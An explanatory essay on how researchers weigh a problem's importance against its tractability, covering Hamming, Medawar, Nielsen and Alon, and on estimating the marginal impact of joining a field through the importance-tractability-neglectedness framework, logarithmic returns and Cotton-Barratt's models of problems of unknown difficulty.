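# How researchers should choose between important and tractable problems, and how to compare fields by expected impact

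## What is the choice between important and tractable problems?

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about what to work on. Researchers face it when they start a doctorate, when they set up a laboratory, and sometimes in mid-career, when they consider changing fields. It is difficult because the problems most worth solving are often the ones that nobody knows how to solve. Uri Alon (2009) remarked in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* that scientists seldom discuss problem choice openly and expect one another to learn it by watching their teachers. Some universities now teach it. Stanford Engineering, for example, describes a course on finding good problems that the bioengineer Michael Fischbach developed with his mentor, Christopher Walsh.

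Suppose a microbiologist has just finished her doctorate. She could join the search for a vaccine that protects against every strain of influenza, or work out how one soil bacterium pumps an antibiotic out of its cells. She already has the bacterial strains and a working assay for studying the pump, and expects an answer within two years. The vaccine would save many lives, but she has no particular reason to think she would be the one to find it.

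Three terms help describe her position. *Importance*, or scale, is how much good would come from solving a problem fully, or from each share of the solution. The vaccine is far more important than the pump. *Tractability* is the share of a problem that people can expect to solve if they increase the resources spent on it by a given percentage, usually by doubling them. If doubling resources would resolve half of what remains unknown about the pump but only bring the vaccine a twentieth of the way to completion, the pump is ten times as tractable. *Neglectedness* is how few resources a problem receives. If 2,000 people work on the vaccine and 10 on the pump, she would add 0.05% to the vaccine workforce or 10% to the pump workforce.

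*Marginal impact* is the good that one more researcher or dollar does, given what others already contribute. She would most like to know this figure, because her years of work would add only part of the vaccine's value. The ITN framework, a common method, estimates marginal impact by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Personal fit* is how productive she would be on a problem compared with a typical researcher working on it, and her working assay raises it considerably. When scientists call a problem "tractable" in conversation, they usually mean that they could solve it themselves in reasonable time, which combines tractability with personal fit.

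### Hamming's lunch-table questions

The best-known case for putting importance first is Richard Hamming's *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk at Bell Communications Research. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, wanted to know why some scientists do Nobel-caliber work while others who seem just as able do not.

Richard Hamming used to eat lunch with the physicists at Bell Labs. After prizes and promotions broke up that group, he joined the chemists. He first asked them what the important problems in their field were, and after a week or so he asked which of them they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it wasn't important and they didn't expect it to lead to anything important. The chemists stopped welcoming him, and he had to find someone else to eat with.

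That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, stopped Hamming in the hall. McCall said the remark had bothered him, and he had spent the summer thinking about what the important problems in his field were. He had not changed his research, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. Within a couple of months McCall was head of his department, and he later became a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard anyone mention the other chemists in scientific circles.

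Hamming concluded from this that a person who doesn't work on an important problem is unlikely to do important work. His argument gets its force from a further claim, that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems which he himself believes are unimportant and will lead to nothing important. If that is true, Hamming can say that his colleagues fail by their own standards, without supplying one himself. He declined to define "significant" and told his audience that they knew what he meant.

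The lunch story is weak evidence. It relies on one man's memory of one table, and the chemist at its center did not change his research. At most, it supports the habit of thinking about important problems. Even then the cause is uncertain, because someone who spends a summer thinking about a colleague's rude question may be the kind of person who would have been promoted anyway.

People who retell Hamming's story often leave out his condition that an important problem must have an "attack", meaning some reasonable way to begin. He named time travel, teleportation and antigravity as three outstanding problems in physics. Solving any of them would bring a Nobel Prize and as much money as the solver cared to name, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time. Hamming said they were not important problems because nobody had an attack on them. In the talk he put this very strongly: "It's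 not the consequence that makes a problem important". In a later written version, a chapter of his book *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, he softened the claim and called a problem important "partly because there is a possible attack on it". The later wording is better because the earlier one, taken literally, would make a problem important merely because someone could start on it, even if the problem were as trivial as counting the bricks in a wall.

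By the definitions above, antigravity is highly important but wholly intractable. Hamming's definition of "important" included tractability, which makes his position sound more one-sided than it was.

His condition also explains his advice on problems that have no attack yet. Great scientists, he said, keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind without knowing how to solve them, and when a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else to work on it. He repeated a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had data that would have shown nuclear fission but had not analysed them because they were busy building more equipment. A microbiologist who followed this advice might well work on the antibiotic pump and read the influenza journals every week.

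### Medawar and Nielsen on solvable problems

Twenty years before Hamming's talk, Peter Medawar, a British immunologist and Nobel laureate, wrote that research is "surely the art of the soluble". People usually set this phrase against Hamming. The quotations website Today in Science History traces it to Medawar's 1964 review of Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation*. Medawar later titled a book of essays *The Art of the Soluble*. According to a reader's review of that book on LibraryThing, he was answering Koestler's complaint that scientists avoid the big, hard questions.

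*Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (L. R. Taylor, 1991) quotes the passage at greater length. Medawar wrote that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, he wrote, and a scientist's professional business is to solve problems, "not merely to grapple with them". For that reason, he said, some of the most important problems in biology had not yet reached the agenda of practical research.

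Medawar would have a scientist first rule out the problems he cannot solve and then take the most important one left. Hamming's advice is similar but much less strict, since he asked only for a reasonable way to begin, not a belief that one can finish. A problem with a promising first step and a one-in-ten chance of success would pass Hamming's test and fail Medawar's. Medawar's appeal to admiration is the weak part of his case because it concerns the scientist's reputation, and a long shot can be a sensible bet for the world even when the person who took it ends up with nothing to show. Some problems may also become soluble only because people struggled with them first.

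A better argument for starting with solvable problems is that they train the researcher. In *Principles of Effective Research*, Michael Nielsen drew on his experience as a physicist to advise people to begin their careers on small, relatively tractable problems and work up to important ones as their abilities grow. He compared a beginner who will work only on the hardest problems to a novice pole vaulter who sets the bar at five metres from the first day. The novice never learns to clear five metres, because failing at that height doesn't teach what succeeding at two metres would have. Nielsen had seen people burn out from taking on only the hardest problems.

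He thought experienced researchers should mix their work too. Someone who attacks only the greatest problems stops contributing in the meantime and loses the habit of success and the morale that goes with it. Two mathematicians pursued ambitious problems in ways that limited what they would lose if they failed. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, kept publishing on other things while he worked on it, though slowly. Andrei Kolmogorov would announce a lecture series on material around a hard problem, so that he would have a set of notes, and often a book, even if he didn't solve it.

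Nielsen warned against spending a career on small problems. He described a "treadmill of small problems" on which the need to publish and win grants keeps people busy. Any advice to start small runs into this difficulty, because the rewards that make small problems sensible at 25 are still there at 45, and a scientist can't tell from them when to move on to bigger ones. He also insisted that difficulty and importance are separate qualities, and that researchers overrate difficulty. The basic idea of the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms, had been around for years before its inventors built one on a small budget. Someone who finds a problem like that, which is important, not terribly hard and almost wholly neglected, doesn't have to choose between importance and tractability, but such problems are easier to recognise afterwards.

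All this comes from one researcher's experience. Nielsen wrote that he had been less successful with big problems than he would like, and he told readers to treat his advice with great caution.

### Alon's chart of feasibility and interest

Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, charts research problems by feasibility and interest. He measures feasibility by something like the expected time to finish a project. This depends on the researchers' skills and the laboratory's equipment, so the same problem can be more feasible for one group than for another. He defines interest as the gain in verifiable knowledge that the project should bring. He thinks many current projects are easy and not very interesting, and many others are hard and uninteresting, partly because scientists assume that hard problems must be good.

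To choose, he borrows a rule from optimisation theory. If one problem is better than another on both axes, erase the worse one. What survives is the Pareto front: the set of problems that no other problem clearly beats. Take four invented projects:

| Project | Expected time | Gain in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 1 |
| B | 3 years | 6 |
| C | 10 years | 15 |
| D | 5 years | 4 |

The rule eliminates project D because B takes less time and yields more knowledge. It can't rank A, B and C, because the projects that yield more knowledge also take longer. To choose among them, a scientist has to decide how much extra knowledge would justify another year of work. B yields the most knowledge per year, with 2 units against 1.5 for C and 1 for A, but a student who badly needs a first success may still be right to choose A.

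Alon's advice on this last step depends on career stage. A beginning graduate student needs an easy problem, for quick feedback and confidence, and can take a more interesting one next. A postdoctoral researcher has little time and needs a project that is both feasible and interesting. The new head of a laboratory is choosing a field for at least ten years and may look for a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects for students. Alon warns against haste at every stage, and he does not let new members of his own laboratory commit to a problem in their first three months.

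The chart makes it easy to rule out bad projects, but the real disagreement is over which point along the front to choose, and the chart doesn't settle that. It also doesn't account for neglectedness. A project has the same position whether five laboratories or five hundred are working on it, so a researcher who wants to know her marginal impact needs to find that number elsewhere.

### Which problem, which field, and what a community should do

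Advice about choosing a problem can refer to three different decisions. A chemist picking a project compares problems within chemistry. A physicist considering a move into AI safety (research meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) compares whole fields. A funding agency, or the members of a discipline setting its priorities, must decide how to distribute many researchers across many problems.

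Hamming's question is about choosing problems within a field. He asked chemists about the important problems in their field but never asked whether they should be chemists, so his talk gives little help to someone choosing between chemistry and medicine. Unlike most changes of project, a change of field requires years of retraining.

A choice that is right for one scientist can also be wrong if all of them make it. If everyone at the chemistry table had moved to the most important problem, the last to arrive would have added much less than the first. A commenter on *The Hamming Question*, a discussion page on the web forum LessWrong, thought the obvious answer to Hamming was that when a great deal of talent already goes into one problem, another person may do more good on a less important but more neglected one. Alon wrote that science depends on a variety of styles and questions among scientists,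 which is why he told them to ask what they would work on if they were the only person on earth. That advice may help keep a discipline varied, but it is odd advice for someone whose aim is to help other people.

### Important to whom?

The oddity arises because the word "important" is ambiguous. The same commenter observed that for most academics it means important in the eyes of their discipline, or at best intrinsically interesting, while for people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, it means having a positive influence on the world. A problem can be important in one sense but not the other. Nielsen lists the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, among the problems whose importance a whole field agrees on, but few mathematicians would defend that judgement by citing the practical benefits of a proof. A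 careful trial of a common diet might matter to millions of people without changing the theory of nutrition.

Readers still disagree about what Hamming meant by importance. One commenter on the LessWrong page takes him to mean success in science, with prizes and promotions as signs that a scientist is on the right track. Others think he meant effects on the world, which also require a reasonable attack. His talk supports both readings. In *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979), as quoted by Today in Science History, Medawar explicitly allowed for both senses, requiring that the answer to a problem matter either to science generally or to mankind. The definition given earlier, the good that a solution would do, concerns effects on the world. Under it, importance to a discipline counts only so far as progress in the discipline eventually benefits someone. That benefit is often large, but a researcher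 has to argue for it in each case.

### A dispute about the rate of exchange

Almost everyone who has written on the subject thinks that both importance and tractability matter. Hamming thought that fame ruined good scientists by making them too proud to work on small problems. He said that Walter Brattain, after his Nobel Prize, and Claude Shannon, after information theory, would work only on great problems and so failed to plant "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow". Chemistry World's *Why working on something that’s just ‘interesting’ is not enough* opens by quoting Medawar, who championed soluble problems, as saying that any scientist who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems. In *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence for chemistry*, Cheng, Ser and colleagues (2024) report three questions that one laboratory asks before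 it starts any project: whether someone has already solved the problem, whether it is relevant to society, and whether it is "remotely possible" to attack it. They also advise researchers who want people to remember their work to avoid easy problems.

These writers do not say how much chance of success a researcher should give up for a given gain in importance. Suppose solving one problem would do 100 units of good and she has a 2% chance of solving it, while solving another would do 5 units and she has a 60% chance. The expected values are 2 and 3, so she should take the smaller problem. If her chance on the larger one is really 4%, its expected value is 4 and she should take that instead. Nobody can measure such chances to within two percentage points, so two people who agree on every principle can still choose differently because one guessed 2% and the other 4%.

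## How is the expected impact of joining a field calculated?

The expected impact of joining a field is the good a researcher's work would add to what others in the field already do. In influenza research, for example, she would add a little to the work of thousands of people. She can compare two projects by how likely she is to finish each one, but that measure makes little sense for a whole field, which nobody expects to finish. Few people can guess the expected impact directly, so the usual method is to split it into three ratios and estimate those.

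### Three ratios whose units cancel

Charity evaluators and career advisers used the three factors informally at first. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want careers with a large social impact, scored tractability (which it calls solvability) on a qualitative scale. In 2017 it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it would use the share solved per doubling of resources instead. With that change all three factors had units:

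- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra researcher

When she multiplies them, "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra researcher. She can use dollars or hours instead of researchers, as long as she uses the same unit throughout.

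Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford University, wrote the same product with derivatives in a talk called *Prospecting for Gold*. He acknowledged that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, since he had only added terms that cancel out, but said that each factor is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. In his version, tractability is an elasticity, the proportional progress from a proportional increase in work, and neglectedness reduces to 1 divided by the total work already going on.

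The product is true by definition. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum writer finm (2024) calls it "assumption-free" and points out that it can't predict anything without an added assumption about how progress responds to effort.

finm also describes a trap in the multiplication. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000, but you have less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and you would almost certainly solve it. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about a half, so the product of the averages is about $250. An hour spent on the box is really worth less than a dollar, because the big prize comes only with the puzzle you can't solve. A researcher makes the same mistake if she thinks a field may be either hugely important and hopeless or minor and easy, and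 then multiplies its average importance by its average tractability.

### One more researcher among N

The assumption that people usually add is logarithmic returns: every doubling of total resources solves the same share of the problem. Call that share *a*. If people have put in R units of work altogether, the share solved is

S = a × log₂ R + a constant

and one further unit of work adds the slope of that curve:

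dS/dR = a ÷ (R × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × a ÷ R

The 1.44 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693. If N researchers supply the work, then

**good done by one more researcher ≈ 1.44 × importance × share solved per doubling ÷ N**

The answer is larger than *a* ÷ N because that is the average contribution of the N newcomers who would double the field and together solve a further share *a*. The first newcomer has easier work available than the last, so the first adds 1.44 times the average and the last only 0.72 times. The factor of 1.44 is the same in every field, so it doesn't affect comparisons between fields.

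Take two invented fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (good done by a full solution) | 10 | 1 |
| Share solved per doubling | 5% | 2% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Good done by one more researcher | 0.000072 | 0.000288 |

Field B has four times the expected impact, although it is a tenth as important and less than half as tractable. Its advantage comes entirely from having a hundredth of the people.

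B's advantage shrinks as researchers join it. Once 300 newcomers have joined, B has 400 researchers and the next one does no more good there than in A. A funder with 10,000 researchers to place would therefore send only about 700 to B and the other 9,300 to A. Cotton-Barratt made this point with two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large. The first digger should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has "higher priority" depends on whether you are advising one digger or sending out a whole team. Similarly, a famous, well-funded problem can be a poor choice for the next researcher even if the world doesn't spend too much on it.

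### The scales that 80,000 Hours published

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors. Importance can be measured in any of several ways, and the table shows two of them.

| Score | Importance: cut in extinction risk | Importance: healthy years of life saved each year | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
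|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | 1 or fewer | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | 10 | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% |

On the importance scale, curing cancer scores 12, identifying all the risky asteroids scores 4, and saving three lives scores 0. Neglectedness can also be scored by annual spending, from 12 points for $100,000 or less to 0 points for $100 billion.

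Suppose that solving a problem would cut extinction risk by 10%, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 10% of it. The problem scores 16 + 6 + 6 = 28. Direct multiplication gives 10% × 10% ÷ 1,000, so one more person would cut extinction risk by 0.001%, which is the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a score of 28. This calculation leaves out the factor of 1.44, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the scores.

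On these scales, field A leads field B by 2 points for importance and 0.8 for solvability, while B leads by 4 for neglectedness. B therefore leads by 1.2 points overall, the same factor of four as before. 80,000 Hours would consider this close, because it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points, a factor of 100. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe this, partly because a very high score may be a mistake that nobody has noticed.

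The exchange rate between the table's two importance columns is its least secure part. 80,000 Hours treats a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion healthy years of life every year by placing them in the same row. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on values, including how much weight to give future generations. This problem affects comparisons between a disease and an extinction risk, but not comparisons between two diseases, because both diseases use the same column.

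How broadly a problem is defined also affects its score. "Combating malaria" will usually score higher than "global health" because someone has picked out an especially promising part of the larger problem, so broad problems look worse than narrow ones even when the work is the same. It is also easy to measure the importance of a broad problem but count only the few people who work on a narrow version of it. For example, almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a handful of institutes try to prevent its physical causes. But much ordinary biomedical research bears on ageing indirectly, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress probably comes from that research. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort and lowers the solvability score to compensate, since doubling that effort would add little to what other biologists are already finding out.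 A researcher could instead count those biologists too. Either method is fine if used consistently, but counting only the institutes without lowering the solvability score makes the field look far better than it is.

80,000 Hours published the framework, by Robert Wiblin, in April 2016 and last updated it in October 2019. The organization now says it is "pretty sure" the order of its current list of problems is wrong in at least some ways.

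### Problems of unknown difficulty

Solvability is usually the hardest of the three scores to assign. Researchers can look up what past spending on bed nets against malaria achieved, but no such record exists for a problem that nobody has solved, so the "share solved per doubling" seems arbitrary.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate it two years before his gold talk, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first of a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The method is meant for problems like proving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, where people don't know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate roughly what it would cost.

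He assumes that each problem has a threshold D. Once people have spent D resources on it, they have solved it completely, and before that they have nothing. Nobody knows D. To represent that ignorance he picks a lowest plausible value, x, and a highest, y, and spreads the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. This is a log-uniform prior, and under it D is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the fraction of the range they have covered:

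chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, so the expected returns are logarithmic even when the problem is all or nothing.

Now suppose people have spent z and failed. They have learned that D is greater than z. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the range below z and scales up the remainder so that it again sums to 1. The chance that one more unit of resource brings success is then

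1 ÷ (z × (ln y − ln z))

Suppose a problem might take up to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and people have spent 1,000 without success. The difference between the natural logarithms of these two numbers is about 6.9, so one more researcher-year has a chance of about 1 ÷ (1,000 × 6.9), or 1 in 6,900, of solving the problem. The chance that the next 1,000 researcher-years will solve it is ln 2 ÷ 6.9, or about 10%. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because there are about ten between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the solution is equally likely to fall in any of them. Using that 10% as the tractability in the formula for one more researcher, with 1,000 in place of N, gives 1 in 6,900 again, because the two formulas are the same.

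The upper limit, y, is mostly a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the limit were a billion researcher-years instead of a million, the next doubling would still have a 5% chance of solving the problem, half the chance under the lower limit. The choice of prior also matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt tried a Pareto distribution, which suits someone who doesn't know even the scale of the problem, and again found that the chance from one more unit is a constant divided by z.

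After another 1,000 researcher-years of failure, the chance of success in the next doubling rises slightly, to 11%. It keeps rising until, after 500,000 researcher-years, success in the next doubling is certain, because the prior rules out any difficulty above y. Many real problems can't be solved with any amount of work, so *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposes a simple correction, which is to multiply the chance by p, the probability that people will have solved the problem by the time their total work reaches y. If p is a half, the next doubling in the example has a 5% chance of success.

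The even spread also fails when people know something about the structure of a problem. If part of the work is routine and certain to take 1,000 units, D can't be less than 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow method is certain to work and would take 100,000 units, D won't be much more than that, and the probability is concentrated around 100,000.

finm used the same prior to correct a common argument: the world isn't on track to solve some enormous problem, one more push would do it, and so the whole value of a solution depends on joining the push. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, that the rest of the world will spend 900, and that a new group could add 200. Taken literally, the group is certain to make the difference. But suppose the best guess is really the middle of a log-uniform range from 10 to 100,000. Then the world has a 49% chance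 of succeeding without the group, and the group raises this by only 2 percentage points. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can err in the other direction as well. If the best guess were 2,000 researcher-years, the group would appear to be wasting its time, when it would still be adding about 2 points. For a problem as large as the ones people have in mind, 2 points may be plenty.

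### The law of logarithmic returns

Most fields contain many problems of different sizes, which people solve one after another. Cotton-Barratt claims that such fields also have approximately logarithmic returns over a reasonable range, and he calls this the "law of logarithmic returns". He means "law" in the sense of Moore's law, as a good first approximation. This claim is stronger than the one about single problems, which described a researcher's expectations before anyone knew the answer, because it is supposed to describe the progress people see in hindsight.

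He gives his reasons in a companion post. Suppose a field's problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and harder problems don't bring systematically larger benefits. Imagine ten problems that take about one year each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred. If people start with the easiest, the first ten take 10 years of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each set brings roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in effort produces roughly the same amount of progress.

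Researchers don't work in order of difficulty, so Cotton-Barratt checked two extremes. If they knew everything in advance, they would start with the problems that offered the most benefit per unit of effort, and returns would again be roughly logarithmic over a central range. If they knew nothing, they might work on every problem at once, which he modelled in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under exact logarithmic returns, the value of further work should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort. In the spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the problems were running out and researchers could concentrate on the few that were left. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this distortion is common, since fields usually find more questions as they grow. He also excludes fields in which one discovery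 is worth far more than all the rest, and recommends the single-problem model for those.

The evidence for a law of logarithmic returns is suggestive but thin. Cotton-Barratt credits Nicholas Rescher, who argued for the law in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. If exponential growth in effort produces only linear growth in results, returns must be logarithmic. But it is hard to decide which discoveries are first-rate. A judge who picks about the same number each decade, as prize committees do, would find a steady rate even if the true rate were changing.

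New drugs are easier to count. The number that American regulators approve has grown roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially, which fits the law. Other things could also have slowed drug discovery, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that running out of easy drugs explains the whole slowdown.

His other main example is the experience curve: each time the total production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. To derive this from the law, he also has to assume that spending on learning keeps pace with production and that separate improvements multiply, so that two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If production also grows exponentially, he gets Moore's law too. The result is elegant because it traces the rapid progress of computer chips and the rising cost of new drugs to a single cause. But the original law needs the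 extra assumptions to fit both, so the chips are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

The most direct test is *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which compares the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data supported Rescher except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Even in the mature phases, the ratio between investment and results fluctuated widely. Mathematics also produced new formulas, theorems and axioms at a constant or increasing rate per unit of effort, so whether returns diminish depends on what one counts. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors may not be a good proxy for progress.

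The square-root result fits his theory, which predicts better than logarithmic returns at the start of a field and worse ones towards the end, when only hard problems remain. Growth from 100 researchers to 400 cuts the value of the next researcher by three quarters under logarithmic returns, but by half under a square-root law. If field B in the table followed a square-root law, about 1,000 people could join it, instead of 300, before the next person would do just as well in A.

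Where the law holds, a field's history shows how tractable it is. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medicine. If spending on medical research has grown by 3% a year and the research has added six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. A doubling takes 23 years at that rate, so it adds about 14 months. This is a far better basis for a tractability score than a guess, although someone still has to estimate how much of the gain came from research rather than from better food and housing.

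### Headcount or accumulated effort

The N in the formula usually stands for the number of people now in a field, because that is easy to find out. But R in the derivation, like z in Cotton-Barratt's model, is all the work ever done on the problem. Past work counts because easy results are no longer available once somebody has found them, whether or not that person is still working.

If a field has been growing at a steady rate, its accumulated effort is roughly its current annual effort divided by its growth rate. For example, if two fields each have 1,000 researchers today, the one that has been growing by 2% a year has accumulated about 50,000 researcher-years of work, while the one that has been growing by 10% a year has accumulated about 10,000. A year of work therefore adds five times as much, proportionally, to the faster-growing field, and comparing headcounts would not show this.

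Suppose field A in the earlier example has been growing by 2% a year and field B by 10%. Their accumulated efforts are then about 500,000 and 1,000 researcher-years, which makes B about twenty times better than A rather than four times. The 5% and 2% from the earlier example must now refer to doublings of accumulated effort, which take much more work than doublings of headcount. If field A doubled its staff for one year, it would add only 2% more to its accumulated total.

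Headcount isn't always the wrong choice. When the benefit of extra work is that a solution arrives sooner, Cotton-Barratt ends up dividing by current annual spending, because an extra dollar brings the solution forward by less in a field that spends more each year. His first-pass estimate for that case is

value of an extra dollar ≈ p × annual benefit ÷ (annual spending × ln(y/z))

He tried it on nuclear fusion with rough guesses: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times the total so far. From these, he estimated that each extra dollar was worth about $22 to society. If a 50% chance of success required 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, each extra dollar would still be worth $11.

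Whichever count a researcher uses, its only purpose is to help her estimate how good the remaining opportunities are. Oesterheld (2020) argues that making this estimate from the count requires knowing the curve of diminishing returns, which is difficult. The logarithm is a convenient default when she doesn't know the curve. She should drop it once she learns, for example, that most of a field's past work used methods that no longer matter.

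### Does tractability vary enough to matter?

Cotton-Barratt noticed in 2014 that his formulas had the same shape as the three-factor method, although he hadn't set out to reproduce it. The benefit of a solution corresponds to importance, and 1 ÷ z to neglectedness. The rest, p ÷ ln(y/z), corresponds to tractability, along with a correction for problems that clearly can't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars. The logarithm shrinks large differences. If the most a problem could need is ten times past effort, ln(y/z) is 2.3, and if it is a million times, ln(y/z) is 13.8. So among problems that people may well be able to solve, tractability varies by about a factor of six, while importance and neglectedness can vary by factors of thousands.

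*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) makes the argument more directly. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved per doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would have a 100% chance, the maximum possible. One ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance, so ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, would bring only a 10% chance. Kwa thinks very few soluble problems are that hard. He believes that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Most problems would therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a 100-fold range. Importance often varies more. For example, Kwa notes that malaria kills 1,000 times as many people as ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves.

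If he is right, a researcher should worry less about tractability than scientists usually do. Someone might agree that one problem is 300 times as important as another, but still want to split resources between them because the more important one "might be 100 times less tractable". That assumes a difference as large as the entire normal range of tractability.

The top of the range follows from the definition of tractability. The bottom rests on an intuition about what people could do with 1,000 times the resources, which for a field of 10,000 researchers would mean ten million. The range also spans a factor of 100, which is large compared with the factor of four between fields A and B, so even a modest error in either field's tractability would reverse their order. Kwa's argument supports choosing by importance and neglectedness when fields differ enormously on those two factors, but it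 doesn't help much when they are close.

Kwa lists exceptions. Some problems have no solution. Some have no plan of attack, and Kwa quotes Hamming on teleportation as an example. Even if physics allows teleportation, the most useful thing a teleportation researcher could do today might be to study another branch of physics and hope it helps, which is unlikely to work. Other problems have linear returns. When you pay people to haul trash from your backyard, the hundredth load costs about as much as the first. How crowded the field is hardly matters in such cases, so Kwa would multiply importance by the share of the problem solved per dollar and leave out neglectedness.

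Linear problems are the least troubling of these exceptions for a researcher, since they tend to involve routine work that she can estimate in advance. Problems that no one knows how to approach are a much more serious exception, because they may include many of the most important problems in science, and people disagree about which ones they are. One commenter on Kwa's post cited a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, saw no promising way to approach the core problem of AI risk. Others in the field clearly think they have one. Someone who accepts the institute's view can't use the 100-fold range to dismiss worries about tractability, because the range applies only to problems that people have some way of approaching.

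Commenters on the post also tested the bottom of the range on a smaller case, in which a high-school student has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One commenter put the chance that the next 100 hours would solve it at more than 1%, even if the problem looks very hard, because the student might find a trick. To go much lower, this commenter said, the student would need strong evidence, such as the news that the mathematician John Conway had tried the problem and failed. Another replied that a student who had exhausted every tool they knew, and couldn't learn new ones, could reasonably put the chance below 1%. A later commenter wasn't sure which view fits real research. A whole academic field can learn new material, which makes it less likely to be completely stuck than one student with a fixed set of tools.

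Excluding extremes may explain part of the pattern. A separate comment listed mathematics problems with the time a single high-school student would need to solve each. The times ranged from about 10 hours for a long multiplication by hand to over 100,000 hours for a research question far ahead of its time, or four orders of magnitude. Without the very easy and very hard problems, the range was two orders of magnitude. People do propose very hard problems as new causes, though they rarely propose very easy ones.

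In a further reply, the commenter called the logarithm "essentially an ignorance prior", a way to spread one's bets before knowing anything about the problem. Someone who understands the problem should depart from it. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Going from $1 million to $2 million plainly offered no appreciable chance of finding a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion offered a good chance, even though both were doublings. Early work can often be justified by the later money it attracts, but in this case much more than $2 million was obviously coming, whatever the first projects did.

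This reply doesn't affect Kwa's range for the student with a puzzle of unknown difficulty or for most questions in basic science, but it weakens the range for projects with a known minimum cost and for fields so new that they have little to double. Another commenter had assessed work on adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation doing it. According to the formula, the first dollar given to that work should have done an enormous amount of good, but no organisation could be found to receive it.

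## When is neglect a reason to enter a field?

The formula gives an almost empty field a high score because it assumes that people do the easiest useful work first and leave the harder work for later. Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* quotes an example from Cotton-Barratt's gold talk. Fifteen or twenty years before the talk, funding mass vaccination was probably the best thing a donor could do. The Gates Foundation then funded a lot of it, and the best remaining opportunities did less good per dollar.

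Very cheap opportunities must also eventually run out. Someone may be able to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but nobody could spend a trillion dollars at that price, because that would save ten billion people, more people than are alive.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

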